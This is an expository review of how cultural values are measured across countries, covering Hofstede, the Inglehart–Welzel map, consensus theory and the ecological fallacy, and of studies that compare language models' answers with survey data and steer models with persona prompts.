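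Here a is the average answer to a question about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). The term b is the percentage of employees who describe their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and c is the percentage who would prefer a manager who consults them. If a is 3, b is 50 and c is 40, the country scores 70. A single employee cannot have a power distance score, because two of the three terms are percentages of a workforce. Hofstede warned against using his country scores to describe individuals.

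Brendan McSweeney criticised Hofstede for generalising from IBM employees to whole nations in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002). Hofstede's roughly 117,000 questionnaires came from two survey rounds and were spread very unevenly across countries. Only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds, and Pakistan had 37 in the first. McSweeney also rejected Hofstede's inference that any differences between IBM employees in similar jobs in different countries must come from national culture. This inference assumes that IBM had a single company culture worldwide and that each occupation had a single culture too, which McSweeney thought nobody had shown. He added that grouping the answers by some other category would also have produced averages that differed between groups.

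Hofstede replied in *Dimensions Do Not Exist* (2002). He agreed that surveys should not be the only method and that nations are not ideal units, but said they are usually the only units with data to compare. He argued that his samples did not have to represent each nation, because he was measuring differences between matched groups. He also pointed to later studies of other populations that found similar differences, and to correlations between his scores and independent facts about countries. He conceded in the title that dimensions do not exist, since he regarded them as tools for thinking and not as things to be found in the world.

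The matching argument works only if IBM recruited from the same part of society in every country. A job with an American computer company around 1970 was probably much more unusual in Pakistan than in Germany. The correlations are a better defence, and they make it hard to dismiss the scores as noise. But they do not show that culture caused the differences, since laws and incomes also vary between countries.

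The Inglehart–Welzel map, whose two dimensions Zhang and colleagues used to compare people with chatbots, also starts from national averages. According to the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*, its ten survey items include questions on national pride and on whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified. Others ask about trust in people and signing petitions. Researchers average each country's answers and then run a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the pattern in a larger set of numbers. Two scores account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on the ten items. That percentage does not cover differences between people in the same country, because averaging removes them.

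Survey answers can be correlated across countries without being correlated among people within a country. For example, countries where many people sign petitions may also have many people who accept homosexuality, but in a particular country, the people who sign the most petitions might be religious campaigners who oppose homosexuality.

The announcement of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the second dimension, from survival to self-expression values, as showing how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. But none of the ten items is about looking after parents. A country's position on this dimension comes from answers about matters such as trust, happiness, petitions and homosexuality. The direct question about ill parents is therefore a much better guide for a chatbot helping the eldest child with a job offer abroad.

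According to the World Values Survey, countries' positions relative to each other have been remarkably stable since the 1980s, even as populations that grew richer and better educated moved toward secular and self-expression values. The announcement calls this shift an "emancipatory moral progression". Survey averages can show that values changed, but not whether the change is progress, which is a moral judgement.

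Some AI researchers use the map as a target. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), for example, uses the ten questions to evaluate AI agents that stand for different regions of the world. An agent can match a region's position on the map and still get individual answers wrong, because many sets of ten answers produce the same two scores.

### Whether a question means the same everywhere

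All of these scores assume that a question measures the same thing in every country. For example, having signed a petition counts as a sign of self-expression values, but in a country where people can lose their jobs for signing, those who hold these values may avoid it out of caution.

Researchers call the required property measurement invariance. In the usual model, a person's answer to a question depends on the underlying value like this:

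answer = τ + λ × value + error

The number λ is how strongly the value affects the answer, and τ is the answer expected from someone whose value is zero. If λ is the same in two countries, a given difference in values produces the same difference in answers in both. National averages are comparable only if τ is the same too. Suppose λ is 1 in both countries and the average value is 4 in both, but τ is 2 in one and 3 in the other, perhaps because a translation made the statement easier to agree with. The average answers will be 6 and 7, so people in the second country will seem to hold the value more strongly, on average, than they do in the first, even though the averages are equal.

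José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this in *Value Orientations from the World Values Survey* (2016). They found that the survey's best-known value scales, including the two dimensions of the map, do not measure the same thing across most countries, and that comparisons are safest within a small group of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied that year that this kind of test applies the wrong standard. They argued that an index can be valid for comparing countries even if its items correlate differently among people within each country, as long as the national scores predict what the theory says they should, such as the level of democracy.

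That answer may be good enough for a political scientist who compares whole societies, but it does not help much with steering, because a chatbot talks to one person at a time. If people in a user's country who accept homosexuality are no more likely to trust strangers, a score that combines the two is a poor guide to that user's values. A developer can avoid part of the problem by giving the model the questions and answers instead of a score, but misleading translations would still be a problem.

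### Cultural consensus theory

Averaging assumes that there is a group view to estimate. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a test of that assumption in *Culture as Consensus*. They imagined an anthropologist who gives people a questionnaire about their own culture without knowing the right answers or which people know the most. Their theory estimates both from the pattern of agreement. It assumes that people who know a subject well will agree with each other, as tennis players do about the rules of tennis, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

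The theory assumes that every question has one correct answer for the whole group, that people answer independently, and that each person has a fixed probability D, called competence, of knowing the answer to any question. A person who does not know the answer picks at random among the L possible answers.

Two people, i and j, can give the same answer in several ways:

- Both know it, with probability DᵢDⱼ.
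- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L.
- Neither knows it and they guess alike, with probability (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L.

Most of the terms cancel when these are added, and the probability M of a match is

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

Solving for the product gives

DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1).

The right-hand side is the observed agreement between two people, corrected for guessing. It equals the product of their competences, and the anthropologist can calculate it without an answer key.

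Suppose three people, A, B and C, answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. A and B match on 86% of them, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 70%. With L = 2, the corrected agreements are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that does not leaves A's competence squared:

A² = (0.72 × 0.45) / 0.40 = 0.81

A's competence is therefore 0.9. B's is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and C's is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. The remaining pair matches these values, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Two people would not have been enough, because 0.72 could be 0.9 × 0.8 or 1 × 0.72.

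Each person's competence then determines how much their answer counts. For yes-or-no questions, the weight is the logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D), which is about 2.9 for A, 2.2 for B and 1.1 for C. If A says yes and the other two say no, "no" is the more likely answer, with a probability of about 59%.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students, using 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions whose answers they knew. The competences estimated from agreement alone had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on a question about who starred in *Spartacus* because it finds what a group believes, and most of the students wrongly believed it was Burton.

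The method also needs few people when they know the subject well. With an average competence of 0.7, nine people are enough to determine the answers to at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. This is much cheaper than a national survey and would suit a developer who wants to know the rules of etiquette in a small community. The method would not measure what share of a country holds a disputed opinion.

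### Testing for a single shared view

With three people, there are three equations for three unknowns, so the model can fit even if it is wrong. Adding a fourth person gives six equations, one for each pair, but only four unknowns, so the data can contradict the model. If the group shares one set of answers, a single competence value for each person should reproduce the agreement between every pair, apart from random error.

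The test uses the table's eigenvalues. Each one measures how much of the pattern a single list of scores can account for, starting with the list that accounts for the most. The first eigenvalue should be several times larger than the second, as it was for the quiz (13.95 and 2.71). The scores on the first list should also all be positive, because two camps that give opposite answers to everything would also produce one very large eigenvalue, but with positive scores for one camp and negative scores for the other.

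In a Guatemalan town, similar informants passed the test on one question about diseases and failed it on another. Susan Weller had asked people there to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, a distinction that many writers had treated as a basic part of Latin American folk medicine. On contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. On hot and cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. Romney and colleagues found that the other 12 did not form a group with its own view. A norm base entry stating which diseases need cold remedies in that town would have described a shared belief that these informants did not have.

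If the test fails, one set of "correct" answers would misrepresent the people who answered. The group may contain several subgroups with different views or have no shared view at all, or the questions may cover more than one subject. The test does not show which of these is the cause.

People in a group that passes the test can still disagree. In *The Cultural Mind*, Atran, Medin and Ross (2005) look at agreement between people that the shared view does not explain. If two people have competences of 0.9 and 0.8, their expected agreement is the product, 0.72. Pairs who agree more than expected must share something beyond the general consensus. Among the Aguaruna of the Amazon, relatives and neighbours agreed more than expected about how to identify varieties of manioc. A study of tree experts in the United States found one overall consensus about how to sort local trees, but also systematic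 differences between landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers.

The theory's term "competence" suits questions about knowledge, such as which diseases a person's neighbours consider contagious, better than questions about values. A Taiwanese woman who disagrees that children have a duty to care for an ill parent may know exactly what most people around her think. Her answer would still count as a mistake under the theory, even though she was asked for her own opinion. Romney and colleagues wrote that "preference" data would need other kinds of models. Asking people to predict their community's answer, as Strimling and colleagues suggested for ratings of appropriateness, would avoid the problem.

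### Comparing models with a human consensus

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to language models. They took answers from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey for ten countries, sorted the questions into 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption, and put the same questions to ten models. Each model received six versions of the prompt, which produced 60 sets of model answers per country. Most were forecasting prompts, which asked how someone from the country would answer, and one told the model to respond as a citizen.

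They called five of the countries "single-culture" (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five "multi-culture" (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). The labels come from an index of how likely two random residents are to belong to different ethnic groups. Among these countries, that likelihood ranges from 1% in Japan to 66% in Peru. The index measures ethnic diversity, and people of one ethnicity can disagree a great deal about values.

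For each country and domain, Pothugunta and Lalor estimated one consensus from the human answers and another from the models' answers. They then calculated how often the two consensus answers matched after rounding. They also calculated the share of variance that the first factor accounted for in each group, and subtracted the people's share from the models'. A positive difference means the models agreed with each other more than the people did. The table gives the averages for five of the domains.

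| Domain | Same answer, multi-culture | Same answer, single-culture | Extra agreement among models, multi-culture | Extra agreement among models, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.22 |
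| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

On religious values, the models' answers matched the human consensus but overstated its strength. On science and technology, the models' answers agreed with each other but often differed from people's. This is worse for a user, who could mistake the agreement among models for confirmation. On well-being in the single-culture countries, the models showed much less consensus than people did.

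The well-being result probably has little to do with values. The sample questions are about how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash income or a safe shelter. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands can give similar answers simply because they live in rich countries. The low match on science and technology may partly reflect the response scale, since two answers are less likely to match exactly on its ten-point scale than on the four-point scale used for corruption.

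A bigger problem is that the 60 model runs are not a sample of a population. Half of them come from five versions of one model family, Qwen, and the six prompts are mostly rewordings of one request. Pothugunta and Lalor also set the temperature to zero, which removed almost all randomness from the answers. Consensus theory assumes that people answer independently, but models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes, as Strimling and colleagues found for American norms. Agreement among the runs may therefore reflect similar training more than knowledge of a country.

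The comparison would be difficult even with independent models. Suppose every model had learned exactly how opinion in Taiwan is divided on the duty to care for parents. If asked how someone from Taiwan would answer, each would choose "agree", the most common response. All 60 runs would then give the same answer despite the division in the population, and no model would have made an error. To test whether models underestimate disagreement within a country, a researcher would have to ask them for the percentage of people giving each answer.

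The measure of agreement also has a weakness. The first eigenvalue can be large when two camps oppose each other, and Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence drops the minus signs that would reveal this, so a divided country could look united. Their figures are most useful for finding domains where the models' answers need a closer look, and are weaker evidence about how much diversity a model would show to users.

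### Culture as a distribution of ideas

Atran and colleagues use consensus analysis but reject the conclusion, which the method can seem to support, that a culture is whatever its members agree on. They study culture as a changing distribution of ideas among people, and treat disagreement within a group as something to explain rather than noise to average out. Some ideas that matter a great deal in a community may be known only to its healers or elders, and a definition of culture that requires everyone to share them would leave them out.

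Atran and colleagues compare cultures to biological species. To understand how species change, biologists had to give up the common picture of a species as a bounded thing with an inner essence, and Atran and colleagues think researchers have to give up the same picture of cultures. They object to studies that find an average difference between two samples, attribute it to "the culture", and then use culture to explain the difference. Scores such as individualism are especially open to this circular reasoning. If the only evidence that a country is individualist is how its people answered a survey, its individualism cannot also explain those answers.

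Fieldwork by Atran and colleagues included three communities in one municipality in the rainforest of northern Guatemala: native Itza' Maya, Spanish-speaking Ladino immigrants and Q'eqchi' Maya who had moved from the highlands. All three farmed the same kind of land in the same climate, but the Itza' used the forest far more sustainably. A national average for Guatemala would hide this difference, and so would the label "Maya", which covers both the Itza' and the Q'eqchi'. Atran and colleagues still began by sorting people into groups by language, residence and self-identification. They then measured how beliefs about plants and animals were distributed within and between those groups, and traced the social contacts through which these beliefs could spread.

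## How much a group label tells about one member

Atran and colleagues compared how much beliefs differ within a group with how much they differ between groups. The same comparison of survey answers measures how much knowing a user's country helps a chatbot predict her values.

Statisticians measure differences among people with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For an answer Y and a set of groups G, the law of total variance splits it in two:

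Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

The total variance in scores is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group means. The share of variance between groups is the variance of the group means divided by the total. If this share is 0, every group has the same mean, and the label does not help to guess a member's score. If it is 1, all members of a group have the same score.

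In the table, for example, answers about the duty to care for an ill parent are scored from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly").

| Country | Mean | Variance within the country |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4.59 | 0.32 |
| Taiwan | 3.81 | 0.87 |
| Mongolia | 3.56 | 1.17 |

If the three countries are weighted equally, the average variance within a country is 0.79 and the variance of the country means is 0.19. Differences between countries therefore account for about 20% of the total variance, close to the 21% that Kääriäinen and colleagues found for a similar statement in the EU.

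The 20% is an average, and some labels are more informative than others. A chatbot that guesses the national mean will usually be close for a user from China, where almost everyone agrees, but often far off for a user from Mongolia. The share also depends on which groups are compared. It is 26% for China and Mongolia alone, but only 1.5% for Taiwan and Mongolia. So how much a chatbot can infer about a user from the label "Taiwanese" depends on where else the user might have come from.

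### What a 10% share looks like

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the group means are d apart, each is d/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is d²/4. A share of 10% then means

(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = 0.10,

which gives d = 0.67. The means differ by two thirds of a standard deviation.

If we pick one person at random from each group, the difference between their scores has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The chance that the person from the group with the higher average has the higher score is Φ(0.67/√2), or 68%, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. Judging by the labels would therefore give the wrong order in almost a third of such pairs.

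The table gives the same calculation for other shares. The last column shows how much the typical (root-mean-square) error falls when a guesser who knew only the overall mean learns the person's group.

| Share of variance between groups | Gap between means, in standard deviations | Member of higher group scores higher | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.29 | 58% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 68% | 5% |
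| 20% | 1.00 | 76% | 11% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 92% | 29% |

Even with a gap of a full standard deviation, which would look dramatic on a chart of national averages, knowing a person's group would make guesses about that person only 11% more accurate.

### The ecological fallacy

The earlier example of petitions and attitudes to homosexuality was hypothetical, but real data can show the same kind of reversal between groups and individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, found one in the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation was +0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. But states with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. Someone who saw only the state figures could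 wrongly conclude that immigrants were more likely to be able to read than other Americans. The likely explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where most of the native-born could read.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from a pattern among groups. State totals and lists of national percentages do not show which traits occur in the same people.

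Robinson also worked out how the two kinds of correlation are related. His equation can be rearranged as

r = η₁η₂ · r_between + √(1 − η₁²) · √(1 − η₂²) · r_within.

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r_between is the correlation among group averages, and r_within is the average correlation among people in the same group. The squares η₁² and η₂² are the shares of variance between groups for the two traits. If both shares are 10%, the equation becomes

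r = 0.1 · r_between + 0.9 · r_within.

Suppose that religiosity and a sense of duty to parents have a correlation of 0.8 across countries but −0.1 among people in the same country. If differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in each trait, the correlation among all individuals is 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01, which is close to zero. A chatbot that had learned the pattern across countries might predict that a religious user feels a strong duty to her parents, even though religious people in her country would, on average, feel it slightly less than others.

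A correlation can also look stronger when it is measured across larger groups. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 among individuals. For the same people, it was 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the nine large census regions.

### The dispute over nations

Researchers disagree about whether nations are a sensible unit for studying values at all. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of data to compare agreement within and between countries:

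- a survey of students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people)
- short portraits rated by representative samples in 19 European countries (42,359 people)
- the World Values Survey in 62 countries (84,887 people)

One study found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for meanings shared within a culture but not outside it.

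Fischer and Schwartz ruled out differences in how people use rating scales as an explanation. They also ruled out the explanation that people rate themselves against their neighbours, which could hide a real difference between countries. For example, someone in a very traditional country might call herself only moderately traditional.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that measured Hofstede's four original dimensions. Depending on the dimension, 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries and the rest lay within them. However, each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of managers or students. Averaging had already removed the differences among people in the same sample, so the share between countries is probably lower for individuals. The paper cites Hofstede's own report that country accounted for 4.2% of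 the variance in individuals' responses to his survey, and a later reanalysis of his data that put it at 1% to 7%.

Some other labels explained more of the variation in values than country did. Seven broad occupational categories accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, although country explained more of the variance in masculinity (18.5% against 12.8%). Age and gender explained very little. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. The figure for occupation also comes from sample averages, so it would overstate how well a job title predicts one person's values.

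How much a person's country tells about their views depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated the share of variance that lies between countries for 243 questions in the World Values Survey. It averaged about 31% for questions on sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for science and technology. Opinions on the importance of family hardly differed between countries. So a user's country is a much better clue to her views on sexuality than to her views on science, though even on sexuality most of the variance is between people in the same country.

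The shares can also change over time. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey data from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. They found that over 40 years, values may have grown further apart worldwide but closer together among countries in the same region, according to *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, a press release from the publisher Springer Nature.

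In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the nation as a unit of analysis. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences among individuals are the wrong way to measure it. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people toward a central tendency without making them identical. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, a result they call the "miracle of aggregation".

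Suppose that 15% of the variance in individual answers lies between countries, 5% between towns in the same country, and 80% between people in the same town. If a researcher averages the answers of 50 people in each town, the variance between people is divided by 50, falling from 80 to 1.6. The country's share of the remaining variance rises from 15% to 15/(15 + 5 + 1.6), or 69%.

Both sides can therefore be right, because they measure different things. In this example, country accounts for 15% of the differences among people and 69% of the differences among town averages. Someone studying why Swedish towns differ from Bulgarian ones has good reason to use the 69% figure, but a chatbot that advises one person needs the 15% figure.

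Akaliyski and colleagues say that averaging removes random noise and arbitrary variation. Some of what it removes is noise, since people misread questions and answer carelessly. If 30 of the 80 points in the example were measurement error, the country's share of the real differences among individuals would rise from 15% to 21%, still far below 69%. The other 50 points would be real differences among people, which a chatbot would need to know about to advise one of them well.

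Taras and colleagues think that occupation, wealth and political freedom distinguish cultures better than national borders do, whereas Akaliyski and colleagues found that ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups add very little once nation is known. The two teams used different surveys and definitions of values, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither result implies that another label would predict an individual's values well.

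### Why accurate guesses flatten a group

A developer might test a model by giving it a group label and comparing its answers with those of real members. If the model has only the label, the most accurate answers will make the members look more alike than they are.

A common way to score numerical answers is by squared error. If the model answers c and the group has mean μ and variance σ², the expected error is

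E[(Y − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)².

The model cannot reduce the variance σ², so it minimizes its average squared error by always answering the mean, μ. For the Taiwanese answers on caring for parents, always answering 3.81 gives an average squared error of 0.87. A model that answered like a randomly chosen Taiwanese person would be more lifelike, but its average squared error would be twice as large because its own answers would vary as much as people's do.

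For people in China, Taiwan and Mongolia, the best guess from country alone is the national mean. The three means have a variance of 0.19, while the variance among people is 0.98. The guesses preserve the differences between the countries' averages but remove all variation within each country. This flattening within groups follows directly from the law of total variance.

Exact-match scoring, which gives a point when the model picks the same option as the person, has a similar effect. Suppose that 60% of a group think the eldest child should stay with her parents, 25% think she should take the job abroad, and 15% think her parents should decide. If pₖ is the proportion of people who choose option k and qₖ is the probability that the model chooses it, the expected score is

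p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃.

A model that always outputs "stay" scores 60%. A model that samples from the group's true distribution of answers scores 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%, which is 15.5 points lower even though it represents the group perfectly. Moving any probability away from the most common answer lowers the score, so a developer who selects models by this measure will favour models that leave out the other 40% of the group.

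Exact-match scoring can also hide or exaggerate differences between groups. "Agree" is the most common answer in both Taiwan and Mongolia, so the best-scoring model would flatten the difference between them by giving the same answer for both, even though 74% of people agree or agree strongly in Taiwan and 60% in Mongolia. Conversely, if one group favours a proposal by 51 to 49 and another rejects it by the same margin, the best-scoring answers make the two groups look completely opposed.

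A model can therefore give the same answer for every member of a group, even if it has learned how their answers vary, because the test rewards it for doing so. If the developer compares whole distributions instead, the model that samples gets a perfect result, while the one that always answers "stay" assigns 40% of the group to the wrong answer.

The most common answer in a group is the best single guess about a member we know nothing else about. A model goes wrong when it makes that guess about every member and treats it as fact. A more accurate guess about one person requires information about that person, such as their earlier answers.

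### When a rare trait stands for a group

People do not always picture a group by its commonest type. They often think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% are. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this with a model based on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea of representativeness. A trait t is representative of a group G if it is more common there than in a comparison group, −G:

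R = Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G)

A trait is representative of a group when it is more common there than in a comparison group. Representative traits come to mind most easily, so people overestimate how common they are. For example, 10% of Irish people have red hair. If 2% of the comparison group has it, red hair is five times as common among the Irish, while all other hair colours together are only about 0.92 times as common. People therefore come to think of the Irish as red-haired, though 90% of them are not.

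In one version of the model, people multiply the true share of each trait by R^θ, where θ is the strength of the bias, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. When θ is 0, beliefs are accurate. When θ is 1, red hair gets 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 and the other colours get 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.83. After rescaling, people would believe that about 38% of the Irish have red hair.

Bordalo and colleagues say stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate real differences between groups. Stereotypes are least accurate when two groups are very similar and differ mainly in how common a rare type is. For example, Americans think of Florida's residents as elderly, but only about 17% are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as it is nationally.

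A modest gap between two groups' averages can produce a large ratio at the extremes. In the earlier example with a 10% share, 9.1% of the higher group score more than two standard deviations above the lower group's mean, compared with 2.3% of the lower group. Scores that high are about four times as common in the higher group, but more than 90% of its members score lower.

The model also predicts that a group's stereotype will depend on which group it is compared with. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but may seem Catholic compared with the Scots. Bordalo and colleagues tested this with T-shirt colours, so that history and prejudice would not affect the answers. They showed 301 participants 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls always wore purple and 12 wore green. When the boys wore the same colours, 35% of participants wrongly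 picked the rarer colour as the more common one. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that each group had a colour of its own, 46% did.

The effect was similar (9.3 percentage points) when the researchers pooled this experiment with others like it, with 741 participants in total, although the effect did not appear in one of the six samples. They also found that Americans exaggerate how much the political views of Democrats and Republicans differ, and more so on issues where one position is especially representative of a party.

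A model that relied on what sets the Irish apart would describe them as red-haired far too often. Accuracy scoring encourages a different error, because a model that always gave the most common answer would never describe an Irish person as red-haired. Written descriptions of cultures probably tend to overemphasize distinctive traits, because people usually write them for outsiders. A travel guide is unlikely to mention that people in a country love their children, but it will mention an unusual rule about gifts, even if only a minority still follows it. A developer who copies such a guide into a norm base without recording how many people agree with each norm will pass the distortion on to the model.

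### Which Europeans the models fit

Developers could also use labels to predict how well a model's default answers suit someone. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, studied this with the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two. They asked each question 20 times in English, without describing any group, and used each model's most frequent answer.

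For each question, a person's alignment score with a model is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale and a person answers 1, the score for that question is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The overall score is the average across the questions that all ten models answered.

The models fitted some people better than others. People in Scandinavia and central Europe tended to score highest, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries lowest. The largest difference between national averages was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria, or a little under half a step on a five-point question. Scores also rose with education and income. People who felt most comfortable on their household's income scored 0.039 higher than those who were struggling most. Less religious people scored higher, and Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern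 Orthodox Christians. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and gay rights may explain part of the religious gap, because most models either declined to answer these or supported equal rights.

Wightman and colleagues tested whether Swedes, for example, fit the models better because more of them are well educated or secular. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, and the differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.032 to 0.029. Something else about the countries must account for most of the gap.

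Country alone explained from 7.3% (for Mistral Large) to 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individuals' alignment scores. For every model, country explained about as much as, or more than, 15 social and demographic characteristics combined. Country and those characteristics together explained 27.8% to 42.8% of the variation, leaving more than half unexplained.

These percentages describe variation in how well people fit a model, not variation in their values. The respondents and their answers were the same for all ten models, yet the share that country explained was almost four times as large for one model as for another. People with opposite values can also have the same score. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, someone who answers 1 and someone who answers 5 both score 0.6. A country split evenly between those two answers would show no variation in fit, even though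 its answers were as divided as possible. The 27.8% figure therefore cannot be compared with the 16% to 21% that Taras and colleagues found for values.

The formula also favors answers near the middle of the scale. An answer of 3 on a five-point scale always scores at least 0.6, while an answer of 1 or 5 can score as low as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large came closest to Europeans' answers, with the highest average scores of the ten models (0.745 and 0.708), perhaps partly because they tended to choose the middle of the scale.

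The results also depended on the choice of questions. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the survey's 21 portraits of Schwartz's basic values. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained much less of the variation than it did with the full set of questions, and much less than social and demographic characteristics did. The full set also covers topics such as climate change, European unification and trust in institutions, where answers may depend on a country's politics and media. A description of national opinion could help a model more with those topics than with a particular user's basic values.

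## Steering by persona and user profile

The easiest way to steer a model toward a group's values is to add a short description of a person to the prompt. The model may be asked to play that person, predict their answers or treat them as the user. The description usually gives only a nationality, an age or a name, so the model must infer the person's values from what it learned in training.

### What goes into the prompt

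The writer of such a prompt has to decide which traits to state. Adding traits describes a person more closely but leaves fewer real people whose answers can be used to check the model's. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) defines each group by country plus two of four other traits (gender, age, education and income). It includes only groups with more than ten respondents in the World Values Survey, which left 2,420 groups in 59 countries.

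Prompt writers must also choose how to present the traits. For *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Marlene Lutz and colleagues examined prompts from 47 earlier papers. Some used names or plain labels such as "a Hispanic woman", and others copied the layout of a survey form ("a person of gender female"). Profiles can also be much longer, as in 2024, when Park and colleagues added interview material to their persona prompts.

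Persona prompts can also differ in voice. "You are a" assigns the model a role, while "Think of a" presents the persona as someone other than the model. In the interview format, the prompt contains the start of a conversation in which the interviewee has already stated her gender and ethnicity, and the model continues it.

The simplest way to turn the output into a survey answer is to let the model write its choice. The other is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. Suppose the options for the eldest child are A (stay), B (take the job) and C (let the parents decide). The model gives these letters probabilities of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.12, which add up to 0.80, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.80 gives 60%, 25% and 15%, which a researcher can compare with the shares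 of people who chose each option.

Persona prompting works badly with some models. When Lutz and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer American opinion polls as members of different groups, it put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying the majority view, but its answers were further from the real distributions than random answers would have been.

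### Early experiments

Much of the early work concerned Americans. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) used persona prompts to create artificial samples of particular groups for social research. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) built a test from Pew Research Center polls and used it to compare models' answers with those of American demographic groups, including when models were prompted to portray a member of a group.

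Durmus and colleagues applied the idea to other countries in the same year. They combined questions from Pew and the World Values Survey and asked models how someone from a given country would respond. They found, as Wedgwood and colleagues note, that such prompts can elicit stereotyped justifications. A model can pick the same option as most people in a country but explain the choice with a cliché about them, which a score based only on the chosen option would not detect.

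Tao and colleagues (2024) told GPT models to answer as an average human being from a given country and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The instruction specifies one average person, so it does not account for disagreement within the country.

Hu and Collier (2024) studied how much a persona's traits can explain. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites them as showing that persona prompts change a model's output but capture only part of how people vary. Part of this limit would apply to any model, because most of the variation in values is among people in the same country.

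### Four ways to mention a country

Most of these experiments used one kind of prompt, so it was hard to tell how much the results depended on that choice. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four kinds. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic and Jordan. Every question was in the pair's language. For Jordan, one version added nothing else, another added "I am from Jordan," a third told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, and the last asked how someone from Jordan would answer. This produced 21,008 responses, one for each combination of model, question, pair and version.

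The score measures how much closer a prompt brings the model to people's answers:

gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

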